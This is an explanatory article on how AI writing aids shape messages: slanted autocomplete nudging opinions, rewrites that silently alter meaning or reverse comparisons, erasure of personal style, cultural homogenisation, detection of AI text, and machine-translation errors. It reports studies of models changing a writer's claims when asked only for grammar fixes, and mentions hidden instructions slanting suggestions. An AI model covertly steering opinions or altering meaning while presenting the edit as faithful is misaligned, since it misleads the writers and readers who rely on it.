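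A writer can reject a suggested sentence and still take up its idea. Bhat and colleagues looked for this in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, using a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. Writers with the critical autocomplete wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

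These odds probably exaggerate the autocomplete's effect, because it continues what the writer has begun. Someone who is already writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the two versions of the autocomplete avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

In the interviews, participants watched a replay of their own session and explained what they had been thinking. Suggestions tended to appear when they paused to decide on their next point. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one complained. Another disliked the favourable suggestions enough to write a rebuttal, so the autocomplete still determined the subject. Checking the suggestions also took time. Writers accepted about 31 per cent of their text from the autocomplete but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. As they came to trust it, two participants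 began to press the tab key without reading the whole sentence.

Once a writer has taken up an argument, writing it out may itself change her opinion. Older psychology research shows that changing what people write can change what they believe, and there are several theories about why. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the writer is uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't quite believe, so she adjusts the belief. Self-perception theory holds that she works out her opinion partly from what she has written, much as a stranger would. A third explanation, "biased scanning", is that the arguments she has just worked with come to mind most easily when someone asks for her opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

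Biased scanning seems to best explain the results for people who accepted no suggested text. They had no borrowed sentences to feel uneasy about, but they had read the arguments and may have repeated some in their own words. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that using an argument matters as well as reading it. A cleaner test would show the same suggestions, at the same pace, to people who are only reading someone else's essay. If their opinions shifted as much, writing would not be necessary for the effect.

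### From essays to private messages

Suppose Ana finds a scratch on the table and sends Daniel a photo. He isn't sure whether the scratch is his fault. He types "I've looked at the photo and", and the autocomplete adds "I'd be happy to refund part of the price." He deletes this, but he is now thinking about refunds. If the program suggested refunds in every such email, he might gradually come to believe he owes them.

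The essay experiments make this plausible, but participants wrote several sentences on a public issue that the researchers had chosen. The 2023 team picked social media partly because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. No suggestion will change Daniel's mind about whether he is free on Friday, but he should be easier to influence on half-formed judgements, such as whether a scratch deserves a refund or a friend deserves an apology. Firm loyalties seem to offer some protection. In a test of conversational persuasion in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party.

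Private messages also tend to be short, and a completion of three or four words has little room for an argument, but it can still affect what people mention. In an experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's repository, 200 people introduced themselves to others using an autocomplete that favoured work, personal interests or hospitality. The suggestions appear to have changed which topics people talked about.

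The gun-law chats run by Argyle and colleagues and the group discussions in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* come closer to private messaging, and AI help did little to change minds in either. But in both, the software worked from the writer's own position rather than pushing a different one, so neither study shows what a slanted assistant would do in a conversation between friends.

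### How long a shift lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions shortly after people finished writing, and the 2023 team thought the shift in its experiment was probably temporary. Studies of persuasion by chatbots give a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for a median of ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 but was still detectable.

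If opinions that shift during writing fade at the same rate, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 after a month and to less than 0.1 after ten. But the rate may differ. Arguments people put into their own words might last longer than ones they heard from a chatbot, but essays written for a few dollars might be easier to forget than a long conversation. Repetition is the bigger unknown, because participants used the slanted autocomplete once, whereas Daniel uses his every day, and each new email could renew the effect before it wore off.

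### Slants that nobody chose

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions with a line or two of hidden text. A company or an intruder with access to the system could do the same, and users would have no way to see it. An accidental slant should usually be weaker. Researchers had to repeat the instruction to GPT-3 because its suggestions kept matching the writer's own opinion.

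Commercial models change how opinions come across even without such an instruction. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 people in Britain each wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the issue, their notes or their full paragraph. Readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped, and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had much the same effect. They exaggerated the views people already had, whereas the slanted autocomplete steered everyone to one side.

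Other studies found different effects. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on AI for an essay on whether money leads to happiness were more likely to produce a neutral one. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that Reddit users' political slants became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT, while incivility fell. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade them. The direction of any influence may therefore depend on the task and the topic, which would make it hard for users to learn to correct for it.

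This evidence doesn't show that everyday writing tools change their users' minds, though one result from Röttger and colleagues suggests they might. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI's paragraph may have better expressed what they already thought, or reading it may have slightly changed their opinion. We can't tell which from this study, because the researchers measured readers' impressions.

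## Rewriting tools, lost meaning and lost style

People who use rewriting tools choose between their own words and the AI's, much like the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues. The user pastes in a finished draft, asks for something clearer or more polite, and gets a new version to approve. Because a first draft exists, researchers can compare the two versions, and they have found two kinds of loss. One is semantic shift, a change in meaning. The other is a weakening of the authorship signal, the habits of wording and punctuation that distinguish one writer from another.

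### Neutral essays about money

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied semantic shift. They first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five had to write alone, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, however they liked. About half of those 55 let it generate a large part of the essay. Of the rest, 12 refused to use it and the others used it lightly, mostly for ideas or feedback.

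A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 from heavy users would be.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the headline figure covers only the heavy users.

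The heavy users noticed some of the change. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but were about as satisfied. So a writer can see that a text doesn't sound like her and still be happy to send it.

### Three models revise 86 essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it is safer to write the whole text first and use AI only to improve it. They used a collection of essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for which 86 university students had each written an opinion piece about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the piece themselves. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so that they could compare the AI's changes to each draft with the student's own.

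One student opened her first draft about self-driving cars with an accident in which some of her roommate's friends, on their way to a birthday party, swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The draft weighed the arguments and concluded that she was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. When she revised it herself, she took a firm position against them. GPT-5-mini's general revision instead supported "continued development" of the cars and changed her refusal to buy one to a refusal to do so "now".

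The model also added a cause for the accident, "impaired driving judgment", although the student hadn't blamed the driver. This does little harm in a practice essay, but it would be a serious accusation in an email to the driver's parents or an insurance company.

To measure such changes across all the essays, the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced each list to two numbers, which makes every essay a point on a chart. If the draft is at (x₁, y₁) and the revision at (x₂, y₂), an arrow between them represents the semantic shift, and its length is

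√((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²)

The students' own revisions produced short arrows that pointed in many directions, while the models' general revisions produced longer arrows that mostly pointed the same way, into a part of the chart where no student's essay lay. The models also changed the grammar far more. They cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5 per cent.

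### Requests to fix only the grammar

The paper's most worrying claim is that models significantly alter meaning even when users ask only for grammar corrections. This result depends heavily on how the researchers made the request. In the version the paper's summary describes, they told the model to fix the grammar but also gave it the expert's comments, which included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording.

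In the appendix's results without the comments, the shifts are roughly two-thirds smaller. GPT-5-mini's falls from 0.042 to 0.013 and Gemini's from 0.033 to 0.012. People who ask a chatbot to check an email rarely attach a teacher's comments, so the smaller figures are a better guide to everyday use.

The researchers also report large shifts after a request for "minimal" edits, but the actual instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that rewrote the essay followed the instruction, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when a user asks for small changes.

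A small average shift can hide a serious mistake in a single sentence. One student concluded that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready".

Call the benefits B and the drawbacks D. The student had written that B is not greater than D:

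B ≤ D

The edited sentence has them the other way round:

D ≤ B

The original and rewritten claims can both be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal. The conclusion stayed the same, so the new sentence contains a reason for accepting the cars followed by a rejection of them. The error probably arose when the model replaced the informal words "perks" and "cons" with more formal ones and put them in the wrong order.

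It also deleted "perhaps", which turned a tentative judgement into a flat statement, and added the condition that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. None of these changes corrected a grammatical error. Yet the edited sentence is fluent and ends with the conclusion the student expected, so she could easily approve it after a quick look.

The same slip would be just as easy to miss in a letter. Suppose Daniel writes to Ana, "The look of oak doesn't outweigh the cost, so perhaps we should use pine." A similar edit would change this to "The cost of oak does not outweigh its appearance, so we should use pine," and Ana might reasonably order the oak.

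### How far the essay results reach

Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count, so we don't know whether the reversed comparison was one of a handful or one of hundreds. The three models were also the smaller, cheaper versions that their makers offered, and newer models have since overtaken them all. Current models should make fewer errors like the reversed comparison. It is less clear that they would stop softening refusals, since a model can do that while writing very well.

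An essay of several hundred words also gives a model much more room to add arguments than a short letter about a delivery does. But a short letter may contain only one important condition, and if the model drops it, the recipient can't tell from the rest of the text that it is missing.

The biggest problem is the measure, because an embedding reflects style as well as content. If "I can't come" becomes "I regret that I am unable to attend", the point on the chart may move some distance although the answer is the same. The two sentences about benefits and drawbacks contradict each other, but they could be close together on the chart because they use almost the same words. All three models made the essays more formal, and this alone could explain why so many arrows pointed the same way. A better test would check whether each claim in the new version follows from the old one and vice versa,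 and the edit of "perks" and "cons" fails it in both directions.

The researchers also found differences in real-world writing. They compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a large AI conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, though the paper's summary gives it as a full point. The AI-written reviews also criticised a paper's clarity less than half as often. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so the papers can't explain the difference, but people who hand their reviews to AI may be less demanding in the first place.

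### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

A rewrite can keep every claim and still remove the traces of the person who made it. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this loss. An idiolect is one person's own way of using a language, and their Idiolect Erasure Rate is the amount by which AI rewriting reduces the accuracy of software that guesses who wrote a message. They trained the software on messages by known authors and tested it on other messages by the same people. An AI assistant then rewrote the test messages, and the software guessed again:

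Idiolect Erasure Rate = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

One of their collections consists of real emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The test used 80 emails by 20 people. A neural network called LUAR, which compares each message with an average of every author's known writing, named the right person for 71.3 per cent of the originals. The assistant then rewrote the emails for clarity and professionalism, which the paper calls heavy rewriting. The Idiolect Erasure Rate was 52.5 percentage points, so the accuracy afterwards was

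71.3 − 52.5 = 18.8 per cent

LUAR got 57 of the 80 emails right before the rewriting and 15 afterwards. Random guessing among 20 people would get about four right, so its advantage over guessing fell from 53 emails to 11, a loss of nearly four-fifths. With so few emails the estimate is rough, and the true drop in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 31 and 71 percentage points.

Some of LUAR's accuracy on the original emails came from signatures rather than style. When Malik and Awan removed the names at the end and any quoted text, its accuracy on the originals fell to 58 per cent, and the loss from rewriting fell to 39 points. The 39-point loss is probably the fairer figure for style alone, and it is still large.

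Heavy rewriting lowered LUAR's score by 66.5 points on personal blog posts. On news articles the score fell by only one point, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the rewriting preserved it.

Asking only for grammar corrections did much less damage. After such edits, a simpler program that counts short sequences of letters and words lost 5 points on the blogs and 3.7 on the Enron emails, though the drop on the emails could be due to chance. LUAR lost 15 points on the blogs after edits by an ordinary grammar checker, which does not generate new text. As with the essays, a person who wants to keep her own voice is much better off asking for corrections than for a rewrite.

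Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice was less successful. It kept some surface habits, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to recognise the author. The main assistant in the study was a very small version of Alibaba's model Qwen2.5, so a better model might follow this instruction more faithfully. Heavy rewriting by larger models was no less damaging, though. On the Enron emails, LUAR's score fell by 53.8 points after rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and by 52.5 after rewriting by Google's Gemini Flash.

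Combining more messages didn't solve the problem either. With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified everyone once it could combine eight original posts by the same person, but its accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent when the posts had been rewritten.

### Friends, strangers and imitators

That study tested recognition by software, but a friend has other clues. Ana knows what Daniel calls the table, which jokes he repeats and whether he would ever write "I trust this finds you well". In one experiment, close friends noticed altered chats. But LUAR typically had about 60 samples of each person's writing and only had to pick the author from a short list of people, advantages that Ana lacks. Malik and Awan accept that their figures measure recognition by computer and may not apply to readers who know the writer.

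Even so, covert alteration could be harder to notice when a person's writing style no longer helps identify them as the author. If Daniel types his own messages, Ana may find a sudden switch to polished prose odd. But if he has used a rewriting tool since they met, polished prose is the only style of his that she knows, so a sentence from some other intermediary would fit in.

Rewriting hides some authors better than others. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent AI models a single piece of writing and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, named the account behind 31 per cent of comments on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their authors. Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model, named 16.8 per cent of the Reddit accounts from the original comments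 and 10.4 per cent from the rewritten ones. Gemini's own success rate with published stories fell only from 18.6 to 15.8 per cent. As with the news articles, the content still revealed who some of the authors were.

These models recognise people who have published a lot, so they are unlikely to recognise a joiner in Leeds. But they can also use what they know about a person's writing to imitate it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, asked it for two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written each one. For 45 per cent of the 166 accounts that the model said it knew and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the person it had been imitating. It is not known whether the imitations would fool a friend, but an intermediary with access to Daniel's sent folder would have far more to work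 from than a username.

### Leave requests from India and the United States

Writing tools can also blur the differences between whole groups of people. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to do four short writing tasks in English. Some had a GPT-4o autocomplete that suggested up to ten words at a time. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour either country.

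One task was to write an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers trained a simple program to tell from the text whether an Indian or an American had written it. The program was right 82.9 per cent of the time for emails that people wrote alone and 60 per cent of the time for those written with the autocomplete. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 53 unaided emails and 65 assisted ones. Across all four tasks, which gave the program more data, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent.

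Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. Indians who used the autocomplete moved closer to the way Americans write unaided, and the movement in the other direction was weaker.

The suggestions affected content too. When people began to describe their favourite food, the autocomplete always suggested pizza or sushi first, and for festivals it always started with Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about their own choices, but the details they included could still change. One person who wrote without autocomplete about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family. Another, who had autocomplete, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any holiday. Agarwal and colleagues see such changes as a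 loss of cultural nuance. Their evidence for this is a set of examples from different people, so it can't show what the second writer would have written without autocomplete.

The Enron emails became hard to attribute after a full rewrite. Here, suggestions of a few words, which the writer could see and refuse, blurred the differences between writers in a similar way.

### Can people recognise AI-written text?

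Readers who worry about such changes may struggle to tell which messages AI has written, since most people are bad at this. The best-known evidence is a second 2023 paper by Jakesch and colleagues, separate from their work on slanted autocomplete. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 4,600 people in six experiments judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. One reason, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), is that readers relied on misleading clues, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author.

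More recent studies mostly agree. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. People did reliably better than chance in only two of the 24 results for text. The review is somewhat too pessimistic, because it counts a result as reliable only if enough people took part. In one study, two raters recognised 97 and 99 per cent of AI-written personal statements, but the review does not count the result as reliable.

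One of the two successes involved live conversation, which is closer to private messaging. In that study, women who knew beforehand that their chat partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had no warning. Only 21 women took part, but the difference is plausible, since few people look for a machine unless something makes them suspicious.

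Practice also matters a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge non-fiction articles, half of them by AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 56.7 per cent of the AI articles, but they also accused 51.7 per cent of the human ones. When one of them called an article AI-written, the chance of being right was

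56.7 / (56.7 + 51.7) = 52 per cent

which is hardly better than the 50 per cent they could have assumed without reading it. They were nonetheless fairly confident in their answers.

Five people who often used AI for writing did far better. Their majority view was wrong about just one of 300 articles. The five looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for tidy structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They remained accurate as a group when the researchers had the AI paraphrase its articles or try to sound more human. Individuals were less reliable. One of the five recognised only 16.7 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, and none of those it had tried to make sound human.

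These readers had up to a thousand words to examine, and in most cases an AI had written all of them. Ana typically has only a few lines, and Daniel may have written some of them. A wrong guess can also hurt the sender socially, since readers tend to think less of people they suspect of using AI.

### What detectors can find

The best software is now very good at recognising long texts written entirely by AI. Desai and colleagues tested several systems on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

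Subject matter can reduce this accuracy. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) found that the previous version of Pangram caught only 36 per cent of AI-written mathematical proofs in its standard setting. Proofs leave little freedom in wording, and the same may be true of a message that says only when a table will arrive. Length is also a problem, because the documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words and Daniel's answer about the deposit has 13.

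The models were worse at recognising AI wording when a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, which is the most relevant case for private messages. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI wording in 96.5 per cent of texts that were entirely by AI, but in only 81.2 per cent of those with human ideas. The test was hard because it counted any text that had passed through AI, however lightly edited. In one set of documents, the lightest edits changed about 2 per cent of the words.

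Malik and Awan coined the term "double erasure" for a heavily rewritten message that software can neither attribute to its author nor recognise as AI-assisted. Their warning is weaker now, because the claim that software cannot recognise AI assistance rests partly on research from 2023, and detectors have improved since then. Double erasure now seems most likely in short messages and lightly edited ones, though light edits also leave more of the author's style in place.

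Light editing is hard to recognise partly because it follows no single pattern. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that the measurable style of AI-edited text varies, although some words are still unusually common, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. Human editing can also change detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, and found that the editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. A high score may therefore mean only that a person has polished the text.

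### Why AI wording reveals little about meaning

Even with a perfect detector, Ana would not know whether she is reading what Daniel meant. He wanted to say, "I can deliver on Friday, but only if the deposit arrives by Wednesday." His rewriting tool changed "I can" to "I'd be delighted to" and "but only if" to "provided". A good detector should flag such wording in a long enough message, even though Daniel's condition is intact.

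Ana might instead read, "I can deliver on Friday, and the deposit should arrive by Wednesday." Most of the words are Daniel's, and the sentence sounds more like him than the tool's version does, but it commits him to deliver whether or not she pays. A detector would correctly find little AI wording in it, but that result wouldn't show Ana that his meaning was intact.

Semantic shift is a difference between two texts, but a detector examines only one. Ana has the displayed text but not the approved one, so neither she nor her software can tell a faithful rewrite from a false one unless the message contradicts itself or something else she knows. Alterations don't require AI either, since a thief with Daniel's password could change "Friday" to "Monday" by hand.

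More detailed detectors don't remove this difficulty. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the extent of AI editing word by word. It then combines the scope of the editing, Q, with its intensity, M:

S = Q × M

If a tool edits a fifth of a message at half intensity, S is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. S is also 0.1 for a message with a tenth of its text edited at full intensity. *MixDetect* can distinguish these two cases and show where the edits are. But its score for an edited word measures how much AI was involved, so a harmless "delighted" could score as high as a "not" that reverses the answer. Deletions are even harder to detect, because when a tool removes "perhaps" or "only if", no word remains for the detector to mark.

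Desai and colleagues also had the models judge who had come up with the ideas in a text, which seems closer to what Ana wants to know. Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person in 99.3 per cent of the cases where AI had only written up human ideas. But the table, the Friday and the deposit in the altered message all still come from Daniel, so the model could correctly credit a person with the ideas and Ana would still not know that the delivery depended on her paying first.

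Daniel is in a better position, at least until he presses send, because he can see both versions. He needs to check that the rewrite keeps every condition, refusal, date and amount from his draft and adds no new ones, which he can do without judging whether it sounds like AI.

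## Machine translation between people who share no language

Daniel can check a rewrite because he can read both versions, but he can't check a translation into a language he doesn't read. Suppose he reads no Portuguese and Ana reads no English. He can read only the approved text, and she can read only the displayed text. If the software drops his "only if", neither can notice.

A professional translator knows both languages and usually works from a brief that explains who will read the text and why. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97 per cent of people who use machine translation are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service workers in Britain, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Some people may not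 realise they are using it, because a chatbot or website can translate as one step in a larger task. If Ana's mail program translates Daniel's message automatically, he may not know that she is reading a translation.

### Fluency and adequacy

Researchers distinguish between a translation's fluency, which is how well it reads in the new language, and its adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it contains. If Ana's reply reaches Daniel as "The table Friday I am wait", he will suspect the translator. But if she wrote that she would be at home on Friday and he reads the fluent but wrong "I won't be at home on Friday", he will suggest another day without suspecting an error.

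Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested who notices each kind of translation error. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They saw four of her messages one at a time, in Spanish with an English translation, and for each one chose which of two photographs showed the place she described. The first and last translations were correct. In the middle two, each visitor saw one randomly assigned type of error, which was either awkward wording, fluent mistakes that didn't affect the choice of photograph, or fluent mistakes that pointed to the wrong photograph.

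One message described how the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The correct photograph showed a decorated floor, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other photograph, a wall of sticky notes.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish, 78 per cent of the sample, noticed awkward wording but not fluent errors, and they chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. Visitors who knew no Spanish also chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading, and they did not reliably notice even the awkward wording. That last result is less certain because only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and they were split among three conditions. None of the errors made people significantly less confident in their choices.

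After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had been right. At the end they rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 for those who had seen harmless fluent mistakes, 2.90 for misleading ones and 2.81 for awkward wording. The differences are small, but awkward wording that misled nobody put people off at least as much as mistakes that misled them. Outside a museum, people rarely get such prompt feedback, and Daniel would learn of the mistake only when he arrived with the table on the wrong day.

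### Nineteen translated conversations

Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied how people cope with such errors. Nineteen pairs chatted through Google Translate, with one person writing in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. They played a landlord and tenant, a client and cleaner, or a parent and nanny, and had to settle a disagreement and arrange a meeting. Each person saw only their own messages and translations of their partner's, and could mark a confusing message with an emoji that the partner did not see. Afterwards, the researchers went through the transcript with each participant.

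Of the 628 turns in these conversations, 236 (38 per cent) caused a misunderstanding or had a translation that a participant later corrected. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so fewer turns may have caused real trouble. When people were confused, they usually carried on. They ignored the confusing part in 60 turns, guessed its meaning in 21 and asked for clarification in only 20. These counts are rough, because they depend partly on what people mentioned in the interviews.

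People could often ignore a badly translated sentence because the sentences around it were clear enough. But a sensible reply looks like proof of understanding. One Igbo speaker wrote "Have a good time", which arrived as "I have a night time". His partner took this to mean that nights suited him and moved on, and neither noticed the mistake during the conversation.

In the most worrying case, neither person noticed the misunderstanding. A parent wrote that one of her children had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an adrenaline injector. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this as a yes. Until he saw the transcript, the nanny told the researchers that he had understood everything. Nothing in the conversation gave the parent a reason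 to ask more questions, though a real parent probably would have.

(A deliberate change could go unnoticed in the same way. An intermediary that wanted to hide the allergy would need only a fluent sentence that the nanny could plausibly answer. But these were ordinary errors, and the study did not test tampering.)

Some participants tried to prevent translation errors by writing more simply. One man who needed a building cleaned kept shortening his request until it read "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow." He said he would normally have asked, "Can you please clean the building for me?"

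Google Translate has improved since the conversations took place in 2021. But the participants who wrote in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog also knew English, which helped them work out some bad translations. Two people who shared no language would have had a harder time with the same software.

### Who gets the blame for a rude translation

When a translation is fluent but gets the tone wrong, the reader has no reason to suspect the software. One tenant wrote, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" The landlord received this as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." He had blamed the software for earlier messages that contained untranslated words, but he assumed the tone of this one was the tenant's own.

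Reminding people that a machine is translating may help. Robertson and Díaz cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people blamed their partner less for errors when they believed software was translating than when they believed the partner was writing in a second language. But Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022), in *Understanding Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*, found that readers rated the senders of machine-translated emails less positively than people who had written in English as a second language. Both results could hold if readers excuse obviously broken sentences but blame the sender for ones that are merely cold or abrupt.

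### An arrest over "good morning"

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017). The caption was an Arabic greeting. Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017) reports that Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours. A manager in Facebook's translation group told Gizmodo that the company's systems had made an error.

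The cause of the error is still unclear. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log discussed it under the post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The caption seems to have been a single colloquial word, short for "may God give them a good morning". Some readers pointed out that the word differs by one letter from one meaning "may he slaughter them", and another found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack in the morning".

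This was a public post rather than a private message, and the police were not the people the man was greeting, but the case shows how many checks can fail in turn. The man could have corrected the translation, but he had no reason to look at the Hebrew version. The most important omission was that no Arabic-speaking officer read the original post before the arrest, although it was available and anyone fluent in Arabic could have corrected the mistake in seconds. A second translation program might also have raised doubts. One of the blog's readers tried Google Translate and got "Become them", which is also wrong but different enough that it should have prompted someone to question the translation.

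The photograph of the bulldozer seemed to confirm the threat because attackers had used bulldozers before, much as the nanny's answer seemed to confirm that he had understood about the allergy. The officers corrected the error by asking the man, but only after they had arrested him.

In a private conversation, the original text may be harder to access. Robertson and Díaz hid it from their participants, and if an app does the same, a reader can't show it to a bilingual friend or paste it into another translator.

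### Translating the message back

A sender can check a translation without knowing the other language by having software translate it back into their own, which is called back-translation. If T is the translation into Portuguese and B is the translation back into English, Daniel compares his message m with

B(T(m))

Ana sees only T(m). The table shows what could happen with four short messages.

| Daniel writes | Ana reads | Daniel sees when it is translated back |
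|---|---|---|
| I can deliver on Friday, but only if the deposit arrives by Wednesday. | Posso entregar na sexta-feira, e o depósito chega até quarta-feira. | I can deliver on Friday, and the deposit arrives by Wednesday. |
| Can you send the deposit by Wednesday? | Podes enviar o depósito até quarta-feira? | Can you send the deposit by Wednesday? |
| The table will arrive on Friday. | A tabela chegará na sexta-feira. | The table will arrive on Friday. |
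| Please send the deposit. | Por favor, envie o sinal. | Please send the signal. |

Back-translation reveals the missing condition in the delivery message but not the change of politeness in the question about the deposit, because "Podes" and "Pode" both become "Can you" in English. "Podes" addresses Ana as a friend, while "Pode" would be the polite form for a customer. An older customer who has never met Daniel may find the familiar form rude, and he would not know why she was annoyed.

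Back-translation also misses a plain error of meaning. "Tabela" is a table of figures, not a piece of furniture, but English uses "table" for both, so translating the word back into English hides the error. A modern translator that had seen the rest of the conversation would be unlikely to make this mistake. "Please send the signal" is a false alarm. "Sinal" is a normal Portuguese word for a deposit, and the mistake occurred only when it was translated back into English.

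The second translation can even restore something the first one lost. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) tracked ten linguistic features through paragraphs translated twice, for example from Russian into English and then into Spanish. Some unusual word orders disappeared in the English and reappeared in the Spanish. Back-translation could mislead Ana in a similar way. If she writes to Daniel in polite Portuguese, the politeness may disappear in English and return when the software translates the message back, so she wouldn't know it was missing from the version he read.

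Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, measured how much back-translation, which turns the translated text back into the original language, helps people judge a translation. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether each of 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance was good enough to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual's review. Ten belonged in each group, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids. With a back-translation, they were right 71.6 per cent of the time, significantly more often than without it. They stuck with a wrong decision in 21.1 per cent of cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 7.2 per cent.

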